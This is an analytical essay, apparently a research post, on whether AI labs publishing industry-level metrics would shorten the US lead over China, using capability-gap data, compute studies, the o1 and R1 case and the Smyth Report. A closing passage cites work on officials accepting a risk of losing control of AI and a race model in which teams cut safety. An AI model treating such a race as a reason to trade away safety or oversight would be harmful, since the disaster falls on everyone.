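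Published papers and code save rivals much of that effort. K3's efficient attention method and its way of balancing work between experts both build on DeepSeek's designs, according to the newsletter article on its technical report. Moonshot in turn released six engineering repositories with K3, including the software that ran the sandboxes for reinforcement learning, according to Diogenes's study notes, *Kimi K3*. American developers can read all of this too, and Meta's recipe relied on MiniMax's methods, so knowledge flows both ways between the two countries.

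People also carry knowledge when they change jobs. The Meta study has nine authors, five of whom did the work at Meta but list another employer or university, including one at Periodic Labs, an American AI start-up. Former OpenAI leaders founded both Thinking Machines Lab and Safe Superintelligence (SSI). But researchers' knowledge of a former employer is current only up to the day they left, and it may soon be out of date because the field moves so fast.

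The remaining routes are less legitimate. Helen Toner (2026) outlined them on 22 April in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*. Toner is the interim executive director of CSET and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023. The hearing was about Chinese theft of American innovation, and she agreed that theft is a serious problem. But she also said that Chinese AI scientists and engineers are "genuinely innovative", and that it would be a mistake to base policy on the assumption that their progress rests only on theft.

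Much of Toner's testimony concerned distillation. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all accused Chinese companies of distilling their models without permission. Anthropic, which gave the most detail, named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and counted more than 16 million interactions through over 24,000 accounts that it judged to be attempts at distillation. Toner considers the evidence for the practice strong but finds it unclear how much it has helped. She thinks distillation is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers can follow American ones so closely.

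Distillation gives a rival little of the knowledge that IFP's premise is about. A company that trains on Claude's answers gets examples of good work, but it doesn't learn how much compute Anthropic used or how performance rises with compute. If anything, the allegations weaken one argument for the premise. A strong Chinese model may owe part of its strength to copied answers, so its test scores alone are poor evidence that its developer understands scaling. Papers that describe experiments and predictions are better evidence, even though they come from some of the same companies.

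Theft can reveal much more. Toner described three cases:

- In 2023 an attacker got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and took information about how the company develops its technology.
- In January 2026 a court convicted Linwei Ding of taking large amounts of confidential material from Google, much of it about the company's AI chips.
- In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American developers.

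She did not attribute the OpenAI or Mercor breaches to China. The OpenAI case is the most relevant to scaling laws, because staff discuss research findings in internal messages. As Toner pointed out, information that a company keeps secret is already exposed to spies. Publishing it therefore gives away less than it would if the company's security were perfect. Still, spies may pass a stolen finding to just one company or government, whereas every competitor can read a published one. Theft therefore makes it more likely that *some* rival knows a metric, but it is weak evidence that most rivals do.

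### Where the premise is weakest

Leading Chinese developers seem to disagree about the best way to divide compute between pre-training and reinforcement learning, which is one of the metrics that IFP wants published. In December 2025 DeepSeek wrote that developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, were spending too little on post-training. In July 2026 Moonshot made nearly the opposite complaint. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, it argued that these developers had moved quickly on reinforcement learning and longer reasoning but had barely increased the scale of pre-training.

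The two companies acted on these views. K3 has 104 billion active parameters, more than twice as many as V4-Pro. It is hard to believe that both companies had long known the right balance to any useful precision, even though circumstances may have changed in the seven months between the two statements and each company has its own methods and supply of chips. If DeepSeek was right in 2025, open-model developers had the balance wrong until then. A shortage of chips doesn't fully explain the error, since they could have moved compute from one stage to the other.

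In October 2025, Meta's researchers wrote that the methodology of scaling reinforcement learning "remains more art than science". Either developers elsewhere knew things that this team did not, or nobody understood the subject well. IFP's premise was probably closer to the truth when it wrote its report ten months later, partly because Meta had published its work.

Alibaba's Qwen team says its biggest bottleneck is evaluation. It wants a cheap, medium-sized experiment that reliably predicts which designs will do best after post-training. If an American developer had found an early measurement that predicts this well across many kinds of model, the finding would count as an industry-level metric, and publishing it would help Alibaba considerably.

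A developer that has never trained at the largest scales also has to extrapolate. Epoch estimates that GPT-6 Astra used 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, almost 100 times the pre-training compute of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Even if that estimate were 30 times too high, Astra would still have used about three times as much. This may not matter much for pre-training, because DeepMind's Chinchilla team made good predictions for Gopher's compute budget from training runs nearly 200 times smaller. But Meta tested its predictions for reinforcement learning only up to two or three times the compute it had used to fit the curve. If returns to RLVR change at much larger scales, only the companies that have trained at those scales would know.

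"Frontier developer" is also a loose term. Elsewhere in its report, IFP lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI, SSI and Thinking Machines as leading American AI companies. They differ greatly in age and resources, so "all" is a bold claim even for the United States. Companies outside the leading group probably know less, because they can read about a method without being able to measure its effects at scale. One programmer has rebuilt much of K3 from its technical report, in a code repository also called *Kimi K3*. The code can run a 20-million-parameter model on a laptop, but the project can't train a model at full scale.

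There is little evidence on whether each company knows what the others know, except for published work, where citations show it. DeepSeek clearly knows about OpenAI's method for capping extreme values, for example, and OpenAI can see that it does. For unpublished measurements, each company has to guess from rivals' products, job moves and rumours. Some secrecy may therefore protect metrics that every serious competitor has already worked out, and the companies can't easily find this out without revealing the metrics to one another.

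Publishing a metric and watching how rivals respond would be a clear way to show that the premise is false. Suppose Google published how the best share of compute for reinforcement learning changes as the budget grows, and several rivals then moved sharply towards that pattern in their next models. They would have had little reason to change if they had already known it. By this test, the premise was false for the Chinchilla allocation rule in early 2022. The test would be practical today because Chinese developers publish so much about their training. A change at one company would prove little, since it might have bought more chips, but it would be hard to explain why several companies changed in the same direction unless they had learned from the disclosure.

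The Frontier Model Forum could test IFP's premise more safely, without requiring anyone to publish a metric. It could choose a model with public weights and a set of tasks, then ask each member to predict how much the pass rate would rise with ten times as much reinforcement learning. Members would submit sealed predictions, and the forum would run the experiment and publish only the result and the range of predictions. If the predictions were close together and accurate, that would be good evidence that the premise holds for American developers. If they were far apart, the metric would not be "well understood" in any sense that makes disclosure harmless. Chinese developers do not belong to the forum, so somebody would have to invite them separately.

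## How much a disclosure could change who is ahead

IFP's second premise is that publishing what rivals already know doesn't change the balance of capabilities. This is almost true by definition if every rival knows the metric. But some leading developers probably don't know some of the metrics, at least not precisely, so the effect of disclosure also depends on how much they would gain from learning them.

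IFP doesn't define the "balance of capabilities". The phrase could mean the order, which is which company or country has the most capable model, or the *capability lead*, which is how many months a follower needs to reach the leader's present capability. A disclosure might cut an eight-month lead to six without changing the order. The same disclosure could reverse the order of two companies that are a month apart.

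### The American lead over China

Analysts estimate a lead by working out how long ago the leader released a model about as good as the follower's best one today. They can't measure the lead directly, because nobody knows when the follower will catch up.

IFP puts the American lead over China at about 8 months. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, got the same figure when it tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro in April 2026. The older American model closest to it in ability was GPT-5, from August 2025. CAISI used a method from school exams that gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, with the model's chance of solving the task equal to 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). It estimated both from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, then converted the abilities to a scale where 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek's model scored 800 and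 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had roughly 13 times the odds of solving a given task.

On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, and the gap has varied between 4 and 14 months. A newer Epoch AI comparison, covering 2026, puts the best open-weight models, the strongest of which are Chinese, 4 months behind the best closed ones.

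But the average difference in scores in that comparison was 8 points, and Epoch AI estimates that the frontier rises by 14 points a year. At that rate, 8 points is about seven months of progress. The four-month and seven-month figures can both be right. If closed models have recently jumped ahead, an open model could match the frontier of four months ago and still need seven months to reach today's. The seven-month figure is the one that fits the definition of a capability lead.

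Other sources describe a near tie. According to Business Today (2026), Stanford's 2026 AI Index found that the gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed". Models from the two countries had traded first place several times since early 2025, and in March 2026 Anthropic's best model led by 2.7%. Caixin Global (2026) reports from the same index that the United States still produced more leading models, 50 to China's 30. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3% and called it the lowest on record, although the AI Index figure was lower.

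Much of the disagreement comes from the units. A percentage gap depends on where the scale starts. On CAISI's ratings, DeepSeek's model is 37% behind GPT-5.5, but adding 1,000 points to every rating would cut that figure to 20% without changing the models. A small percentage gap can also represent a long time. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from late 2025, scores 154.0 on Epoch AI's index, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scores 145.3. That difference of less than 6% amounts to about seven and a half months of progress. The margin of error for Qwen3-Max alone covers more than 11 months of progress.

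The choice of tests matters just as much. By DeepSeek's own benchmarks, V4-Pro was about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI found a much bigger gap, partly because it included tests that developers could not see in advance. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, V4-Pro scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, a private test of translating software into other programming languages, they scored 44% and 78%. SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026) compared 194 pairs of self-reported and verified scores and found that companies' own figures were about 5 percentage points too high, with no significant difference between American and Chinese companies. SPAR's estimate of the gap between the countries ranged from 1.4% to 6.8% depending on the metric.

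Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, got especially mixed results. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the evaluator Arena's tests of front-end coding (building the visible part of a website). The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that K3 had overturned the conventional estimate of a six-to-eight-month US lead.

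Government testers found a clear gap in hacking ability between Kimi K3 and the best American models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5. The testers also asked the models to exploit 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. The leading models gained the ability to run arbitrary code in 20 cases on average, and K3 never did. Chris McGuire put the gap in cyber capabilities at about six months in a discussion at the Council on Foreign Relations.

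Task length may explain some of this. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. But Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, notes that the gap was larger on long tasks than on narrow ones. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models, but he was quoting UK AISI's finding.

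The lead is roughly six to eight months on demanding work and smaller on simpler tasks. All of these figures compare released models, so a company that keeps its best model to itself for months is further ahead than the figures show.

Leading American companies are mostly closer to one another than to China. On Epoch AI's index, Gemini 3 Pro is 2 points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, 4 ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and nearly 7 ahead of xAI's Grok 4. At 14 points a year, those gaps equal 1.7, 3.5 and 5.6 months of progress. The margins of error for Google and OpenAI overlap, so it is uncertain which of the two is ahead. Grok 4, which came out four months before Gemini 3 Pro, is closer to the Chinese model Qwen3-Max than to Gemini. All these models are from 2025 and the companies have since released better ones, but the figures give an idea of how small the gaps can be.

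### Chips

IFP credits the 8-month American lead mainly to chips, estimating that the United States has about ten times as much AI compute as China. The evidence for the tenfold figure is thin, since the report's footnote cites only "forthcoming work". In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, published by the Hoover Institution in November 2026, Dan Wang puts the compute advantage at a similar level, about seven times, and the lead at six to nine months.

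The gap in chip production is much wider. IFP says that controls on chipmaking equipment have given the United States a 50- to 100-fold advantage in producing AI compute. China makes up much of the difference with chips from abroad, and IFP describes four ways it gets them:

- The US government has approved some sales, including of Nvidia's H200.
- Smugglers bring in restricted chips.
- Chip factories such as TSMC's may produce chips for companies in third countries that are secretly buying for China.
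- Chinese developers rent chips in foreign data centres. The White House says that Moonshot trained K3 this way, on Nvidia GB300s in Thailand.

A US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is aimed mainly at rented chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. The rule also tightens checks on chip factories and requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American-owned buyers. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around limits on shipping chips.

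Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that chip controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. If the controls work, they will widen the gap that any disclosure would narrow.

### Distillation

IFP says that stopping Chinese companies from distilling American models could add about another 7 months to the American lead, "per a US industry estimate". It doesn't say who made the estimate or how, and American developers have an interest in a high number. As Just Security points out, outsiders can hardly measure how much a distillation campaign helps. The gain probably depends on which capability a company is trying to copy and how well it can use the data.

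Disclosure probably has a considerable effect on who is ahead. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) argues that distillation lets Chinese developers progress faster than they could alone. The American company's computers produce the answers used for training, so the Chinese developer can spend its own scarce compute on something else. Once one Chinese company has absorbed the gains, others can distil from its model.

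*China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, from the America First Policy Institute, also cites Chinese models' steady lag of a few months behind American ones since early 2025 as evidence of a repeated cycle of copying. This evidence is weak, because the lag would be just as steady if developers in both countries improved at the same rate and the Chinese ones always had a tenth as much compute.

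### How much comes from compute and how much from method

If nearly all of the difference between models came from compute, revealing a method would change little. Two studies from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) help estimate how much methods contribute.

For the first, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected data on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and fitted this equation:

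ln(y/(1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀ C + period effect + developer effect + model effect

- y is the model's score, adjusted for guessing, so the left-hand side is the logarithm of its odds of answering correctly.
- C is training compute. The fitted β is 0.79, so ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds.
- The period effect captures methods that spread across the whole industry.
- The developer effect captures whatever one company does consistently better than others, which the study calls its "secret sauce".
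- The model effect is everything left over.

Raising 10 to the power of an effect divided by β gives the equivalent multiple of compute. For example, the period effect for the last third of the data is 0.69, and 10^(0.69/0.79) is 7.5, so shared progress over about two years had the same effect as using 7.5 times as much compute.

Developers differ widely in how efficiently they use compute. Mertens and colleagues estimate that Microsoft used it about 60 times as efficiently as small developers did, and DeepSeek 2.3 times. Their coefficients imply factors of about 10 for OpenAI, 9 for Anthropic, 7 for Alibaba's Qwen and 6 for Google. This does not show a general American advantage in methods, although the estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic are very imprecise. Even among models from the same developer, one near the top of the range was 41 times as efficient as one near the bottom, after allowing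 for compute and release date. Some of that gap reflects specialised models and noise, but it also suggests that a company with a good method does not always get its full benefit.

Compute mattered far more than methods at the frontier. The best model in the study's first period was Meta's Llama 2 70B. The best in its last was GPT-4.5, which by the study's figures used about 5,000 times as much training compute. The log-odds rose by 2.5 from the first model to the second. More compute added 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and OpenAI's developer effect 0.3, while GPT-4.5's own model effect subtracted 1.3.

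The figure for GPT-4.5's compute, about 4 × 10²⁷ operations, is an outside estimate and looks too high, since it is four times Epoch's estimate for the much newer GPT-6 Astra. If the true number were a tenth as large, the contribution of compute would fall from 2.9 to about 2.1 and GPT-4.5 would look less inefficient, but compute would still account for most of the improvement. Mertens and colleagues also repeated the analysis without such estimates, and compute was still the largest contributor.

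Methods can still affect who leads, because the American advantage over China at any one time is only about tenfold. A method worth a factor of 5 is very valuable against a gap of that size, even though it is negligible compared with the 5,000-fold increase over two years. The same study found that methods mattered much more below the frontier. The compute needed for a modest score fell 50-fold among major developers, with shared and company-specific methods contributing about equally. The study left out reasoning models, which developers train with large amounts of reinforcement learning and which now matter most.

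*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that better methods made training about 20,000 times as efficient over nine years. In the second MIT study, Gundlach and colleagues tried to trace gains of this size to particular inventions. They trained small language models, removing one modern component at a time, and measured how much more compute each model then needed.

Most components gave a gain of less than 2 times on their own. These gains also overlapped, so the measured combined improvement was 7.9 times, not the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying them. By extrapolating to the compute used in 2023, the study could account for a total gain of 3,360 times. Two changes made up 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale, and both helped more at larger scales. By far the bigger was the switch from an older network design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which nearly all language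 models now use. The other was the Chinchilla rule.

These experiments were small, using models with at most 29 million parameters, and the study covers no method newer than 2023. Still, it suggests that most findings a company might reveal would help less than doubling compute would, and that a few would help far more.

### An illustrative model of a shortened lead

A simple model can turn these factors into months. It is only an illustration, and several of its inputs are guesses.

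Suppose that a follower's effective compute (compute times efficiency) grows by a factor g each year. In t months it grows by g^(t/12). A rival then publishes a method that multiplies effective compute by m. The follower has skipped the wait until g^(t/12) equals m, which is 12 × log m / log g months. Allowing for what the follower already knows and how much of the method it can use gives:

months off the lead = 12 × (1 − k) × u × log m / log g

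- k is the chance that the follower already has the method.
- u is the share of the gain that it can use, measured on the logarithmic scale. With u = 0.5, a method worth a factor of 4 gives the follower a factor of 2.

The formula assumes that the leader already uses the method and gains nothing from publishing it.

Estimates of g vary widely. Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction has efficiency improving about 2.1-fold a year up to 2023. Training compute for notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year, and multiplying the two gives 9. IFP thinks that efficiency may now be rising at least tenfold a year, counting improvements in post-training, data and the software around the model. That would make g about 43. With u = 1, values of 10 and 30 give these results:

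| Value of the method (m) | Chance the rival has it (k) | Months off the lead, g = 10 | Months off the lead, g = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.05 (1.5 days) | 0.03 (1 day) |
| 2 | 0 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.36 (11 days) | 0.24 (7 days) |
| 10 | 0 | 12 | 8.1 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

A tenfold increase in effective compute equals 8.1 months of progress when g is 30, almost exactly the lead that IFP attributes to a tenfold advantage in compute. The match may be a coincidence, because a country's total compute is different from the compute one company uses to train one model. If g is 10, a tenfold advantage should produce a lead of 12 months. Chinese developers would then have to be making up about four months in other ways, such as better methods or distillation.

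By the industry's 7-month estimate, distillation helps Chinese developers as much as giving them a method worth a factor of 4 if g is 10, or 7 if g is 30. Few published findings are worth as much. Moonshot reported that K3 was 2.5 times as efficient as K2, a gain that includes all the improvements the company had made in a year.

Whether a disclosure matters depends mostly on k. For the general regularities of pre-training, k is probably above 0.9 for the leading Chinese developers, and publishing them would shorten the United States' lead by a few days at most. For precise findings about RLVR, nobody has shown that k is that high, and the lead could shrink by much more. For comparison, the Chinchilla rule's factor of 3.7 is equivalent to 4.6 to 6.8 months at these values of g.

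The 11 days in the rows with k = 0.9 are an average. In nine cases out of ten the disclosure changes nothing, and in the tenth it shortens the lead by 3.6 months. A government that could tolerate losing 11 days might be much less willing to take a 10% chance of losing nearly half of an 8-month lead.

When progress is faster, a rival saves less time by learning a secret, because it would reach the same level sooner anyway, but the secret still adds as much capability. If automated research pushed g up to 1,000, learning a method worth a factor of 2 would save a rival only 1.2 months, but at that pace two companies 1.2 months apart could have very different models.

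### Chip shortages, scale and small gains

In the formula, the time a disclosed method saves a rival depends on how fast the rival's effective compute grows, not on how many chips it has. Chip controls affect the result by slowing that growth. If they held Chinese developers to fivefold growth a year, a method that doubles effective compute would save them 5.2 months, compared with 3.6 at tenfold growth. Tighter chip controls therefore lengthen the American lead but also make American methods more valuable to China.

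A shortage of chips can also reduce u, because some methods help only at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer's advantage over the older design grows about 1.6-fold with each fourfold increase in compute. By that estimate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would get less than half the advantage. If the invention is worth a factor of several hundred, the developer still saves more than four-fifths as many months as it would with the leader's compute. But a method worth only a factor of 2 at the leader's scale could be worth nothing to that developer if its value shrank as quickly. Nobody knows how common such methods are in RLVR.

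IFP asks companies to share a long list of information, and small gains add up. Ten findings that each improve efficiency by 10% would together be worth a factor of 2.6, or 5 months when g is 10. But they would probably overlap. If they combined as poorly as the components in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, which would have saved about two-thirds of the predicted months, they would be worth 3.3 months. With k = 0.9 for each finding, the expected total falls to about 10 days. It makes sense to judge such a list as a whole, because each item can look harmless on its own.

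### Companies and countries

Disclosure can change the order of companies without much changing the order of countries. Suppose Google had published a method worth a factor of 2 at the end of 2025, and that no rival already had it but all could use it fully. The table starts from the gaps on Epoch AI's index and credits each follower with 3.6 months, the result for g = 10. It ignores any change in how much the companies invest afterwards.

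| Company and model | Months behind the leader before | Months behind the leader after |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | 0 | 1.9 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.2 | 1.7 | 0 |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| xAI, Grok 4 | 5.6 | 4.0 |
| Alibaba, Qwen3-Max | 7.5 | 5.8 |

Google falls from first place to third, but the American lead over China shrinks by only 1.7 months, because OpenAI takes first place and has gained as much as Alibaba. When every follower gains equally, the national lead can't fall by more than the gap between the top two American companies. A company can therefore have good commercial reasons to keep a method secret even when publishing it would barely reduce its country's lead.

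If the other American companies already have the method and only Chinese developers lack it, no American company gains anything from disclosure and Google stays in first place. But the lead over China falls by the full 3.6 months, from 7.5 to 3.9.

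## What rivals learn from a result without the method

IFP's second premise concerns what rivals know, but a company can know how to do something without being sure it is worth doing. It can find out from a published figure that reveals nothing about technique. If a developer announces that ten times as much reinforcement learning doubled its model's score on a hard test, a rival that already has the method may move thousands of chips to the problem the next day. The formula in the previous section leaves this out because it counts a rival as having a method even if the rival has never thought it worth using at scale.

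A result can help a rival in three ways. The rival can learn that a goal is achievable (*proof of possibility*), become surer of a direction it already suspected was right (*confirmation*), or combine several items, each harmless alone, to learn something that none of them reveals by itself (*combination*).

Confirmation that something works matters most to a rival that has not already decided to try it. Suppose a training programme costs $100 million and would be worth $300 million if it worked and nothing if it failed. A company that cares only about the average outcome should go ahead if it puts the chance of success above one in three. A rival that puts the chance at 20% would stay out, but news of someone else's success might raise its estimate to 80% and lead it to start. A company that had already put the chance at 60% would have started anyway, so the news changes only how much it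 spends.

Rivals can also learn by combining separate figures. Suppose an analyst estimates from a developer's power supply that it runs 500,000 chips. The developer publishes that 40% of them serve customers and later, in another document, that a quarter of the rest run reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Anyone can then work out that about 75,000 chips are doing RLVR, or 162 million chip-hours over 90 days. A rival that has used more chip-hours than that on RLVR and has a worse model learns that a better method exists.

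### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a language model that writes out its working step by step, in a long *chain of thought*, before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) included two charts of the model's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students. In one chart, accuracy rose steadily with the amount of reinforcement learning, and in the other, with the time the model spent thinking. Both charts showed compute on a logarithmic scale with no amounts marked.

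OpenAI did not publish the algorithm, the training problems or the budget. It also hid the model's raw reasoning from users, apart from a few examples, and gave "competitive advantage" as one of its reasons. It did publish scores. These are percentages of questions that each model answered correctly with a single attempt:

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 9.3 | 44.6 | 74.4 |
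| GPQA Diamond, physics | 59.5 | 89.4 | 92.8 |
| GPQA Diamond, biology | 61.6 | 65.9 | 69.2 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 88.0 | 92.3 | 90.8 |

OpenAI's results hinted at its method because the gains varied by subject. They were very large in mathematics and physics but small in biology. OpenAI also reported that human judges strongly preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o for coding, data analysis and mathematics, but not for some writing tasks. A competitor could reasonably guess that OpenAI had trained the model mostly on problems whose answers a program can check.

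The general direction was already known. Willison's *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* describes o1 as an extension of asking a model to think step by step, a trick researchers had published in May 2022. According to *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, Sequoia Capital's notes to a podcast interview, many leading developers had also long wanted to combine language models with the kind of reinforcement learning behind AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program. So o1 mostly confirmed a direction they already wanted to pursue. The new information was how large the gain was and how steadily the curves rose, which suggested that more spending would buy more capability.

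DeepSeek released a preview of its reasoning model on 20 November 2024, 69 days after o1. It released the full model, DeepSeek-R1, with its weights and a paper on its training, on 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, compared with 79.2% for the December version of o1.

The R1 paper gave competitors far more than OpenAI had. To train an experimental version called R1-Zero, DeepSeek had the model attempt each problem several times and rewarded each attempt according to how it compared with the others:

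advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If one attempt in four is correct and scores 1 while the rest score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then makes attempts with positive advantages more likely. Simple rules checked the answers and their format, and no one had to write example solutions. R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. DeepSeek also reported that rewarding individual reasoning steps and using a tree search like AlphaGo's had both failed.

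The 130-day interval shows that hiding the method did not keep OpenAI ahead for long on this kind of problem, but it doesn't show that the o1 announcement saved DeepSeek any time. DeepSeek may have been heading for R1 anyway, since it had published the reward formula in February 2024, seven months before o1, in a paper on training models for mathematics. But R1-Zero's 100,000 chip-hours amount to about eight days on 512 chips, so DeepSeek could have decided to scale up only after seeing OpenAI's charts and still finished by January. DeepSeek may also have learned from o1's answers, though OpenAI had left less to copy by hiding the reasoning.

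Alibaba and Moonshot also released reasoning models within those four months, and the fact that several companies moved at once is slightly better evidence for confirmation. But the timing might be similar because they had all been reading the same research. DeepSeek's internal records would help more if they showed when it first gave the project a large share of its chips.

### The Smyth Report

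On 12 August 1945, six days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the United States government released a general history of the atomic bomb project by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. Smyth and the project's scientific adviser, Richard Tolman, had agreed on a rule much like IFP's for what it could include. Each item had to help readers understand the project or be useful to scientists. It also had to meet one of three conditions: competent scientists already knew it or could deduce it, it had no real bearing on making bombs, or a group of 15 could discover it within a year in a good college laboratory.

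The book therefore covered basic physics and left out the design of the bomb, most of the metallurgy and much of the chemistry. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, worried less about revealing the broad picture, such as which ways of producing bomb material had worked, than about revealing details, because he expected newspapers to report the broad picture anyway. Some critics at the time thought the broad picture was the more important secret, because rivals who knew which methods had worked would find the details themselves.

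In January 1946, the Soviet Union printed about 30,000 copies of a Russian translation of the Smyth Report, the US government's 1945 account of its atomic bomb project. Soviet scientists consulted it when they ran into obstacles. Bertrand Goldschmidt, a French pioneer of nuclear weapons, later called its details invaluable to any country starting atomic work, because nothing matters more in such a wide field than knowing in advance which approaches can succeed. He still thought publishing it was wise on balance, since complete silence would have led to leaks.

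The historian Michael Gordin gives a similar account in *Red Cloud at Dawn*. According to a review in the Shepherd Express, he concludes that the published details were not enough to build a bomb but gave a highly organised state a general blueprint. He says the Soviets learned what they needed through both spies and careful analysis of open sources.

The first edition of the Smyth Report mentioned that a "poisoning" effect, in which the products of fission interfere with the chain reaction, had nearly stopped the reactors at Hanford, the American plutonium works. General Groves had the sentence removed from the next edition. The Russian translators worked mainly from that later edition, but their version includes the missing sentence word for word, so they had evidently compared the two. The deletion pointed them to a problem that the Americans considered sensitive. A company that suddenly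 stops publishing a figure may give rivals a similar hint.

Hiroshima had shown everyone, including the Soviet Union, that a bomb was possible before the Smyth Report came out, and Soviet scientists had started work much earlier. Time magazine reported that two RAND Corporation researchers had worked out from Russian scientific journals that the Soviet programme had been running for most of the war. The first Soviet test came on 29 August 1949, just over four years after the first American one, and Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* describes it as a surprise even to people who had more or less predicted the date. As with R1, nobody can infer the effect of one publication from that interval, because the Soviets also had spies inside the American project.

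Knowing which approach worked was probably worth more to a rival atomic bomb program in 1945 than it is to an AI developer today. Testing a way to enrich uranium could take a factory, whereas an AI developer can test many training methods on small models. The difference is smaller for methods whose benefits appear only in the largest training runs, where a failed test may cost as much as a successful one.

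### Which disclosures send these signals

Proof that something is possible usually comes from a single company, the first to succeed. An industry-level metric describes what several developers have achieved, so most of them already know it is possible. IFP's list contains at least one exception. Under the general science of AI, it includes whether simulated environments are a viable way to develop capabilities in fields outside AI. If one developer has made simulations work for, say, laboratory chemistry, every rival would learn from its "yes" that the problem is solvable.

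Releasing a model also proves to rivals that its capabilities are possible, whatever the company says about its training. Publishing the model's test scores four months before release would give rivals that proof four months sooner, while publishing them on release day would add much less.

Industry-level metrics can show developers whether their choices were right. DeepSeek and Moonshot have publicly disagreed about how to divide compute between pre-training and reinforcement learning. Both companies know how to do both kinds of training, but an authoritative figure could settle the disagreement, and whichever company had bet wrongly would gain. IFP's first premise would therefore have to cover confidence as well as knowledge, because leading developers would need to be sure enough of a metric to have acted on it already.

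Rivals who combine disclosures rely mainly on company-level figures, but industry-level metrics make those figures more revealing. A rival that knows only that a competitor has 75,000 chips doing RLVR can infer little about the competitor's next model. If it also has a reliable formula relating RLVR compute to performance, it can estimate how good that model will be. A company that publishes its chip allocation might therefore give away little at first, but the figure could become more revealing if someone else later publishes a general scaling law.

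### Why knowing a rival's position can raise the danger

Disclosure could also change how carefully companies behave, even if nobody catches up. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials in a race might tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were to fall behind. A figure showing that a rival is ahead could increase the fear of falling behind. The paper also argues that racing promotes secrecy, so secrecy may partly result from a race that disclosure alone wouldn't stop.

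*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a single contest between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, so at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

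Information changes how much safety each team gives up. If nobody knows any team's capability, even its own, all teams choose the same safety level s and each wins with probability 1/n. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut also adds a risk of ε in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain equals the loss when s = μ/(en), so teams choose that level, or full safety if it exceeds 1.

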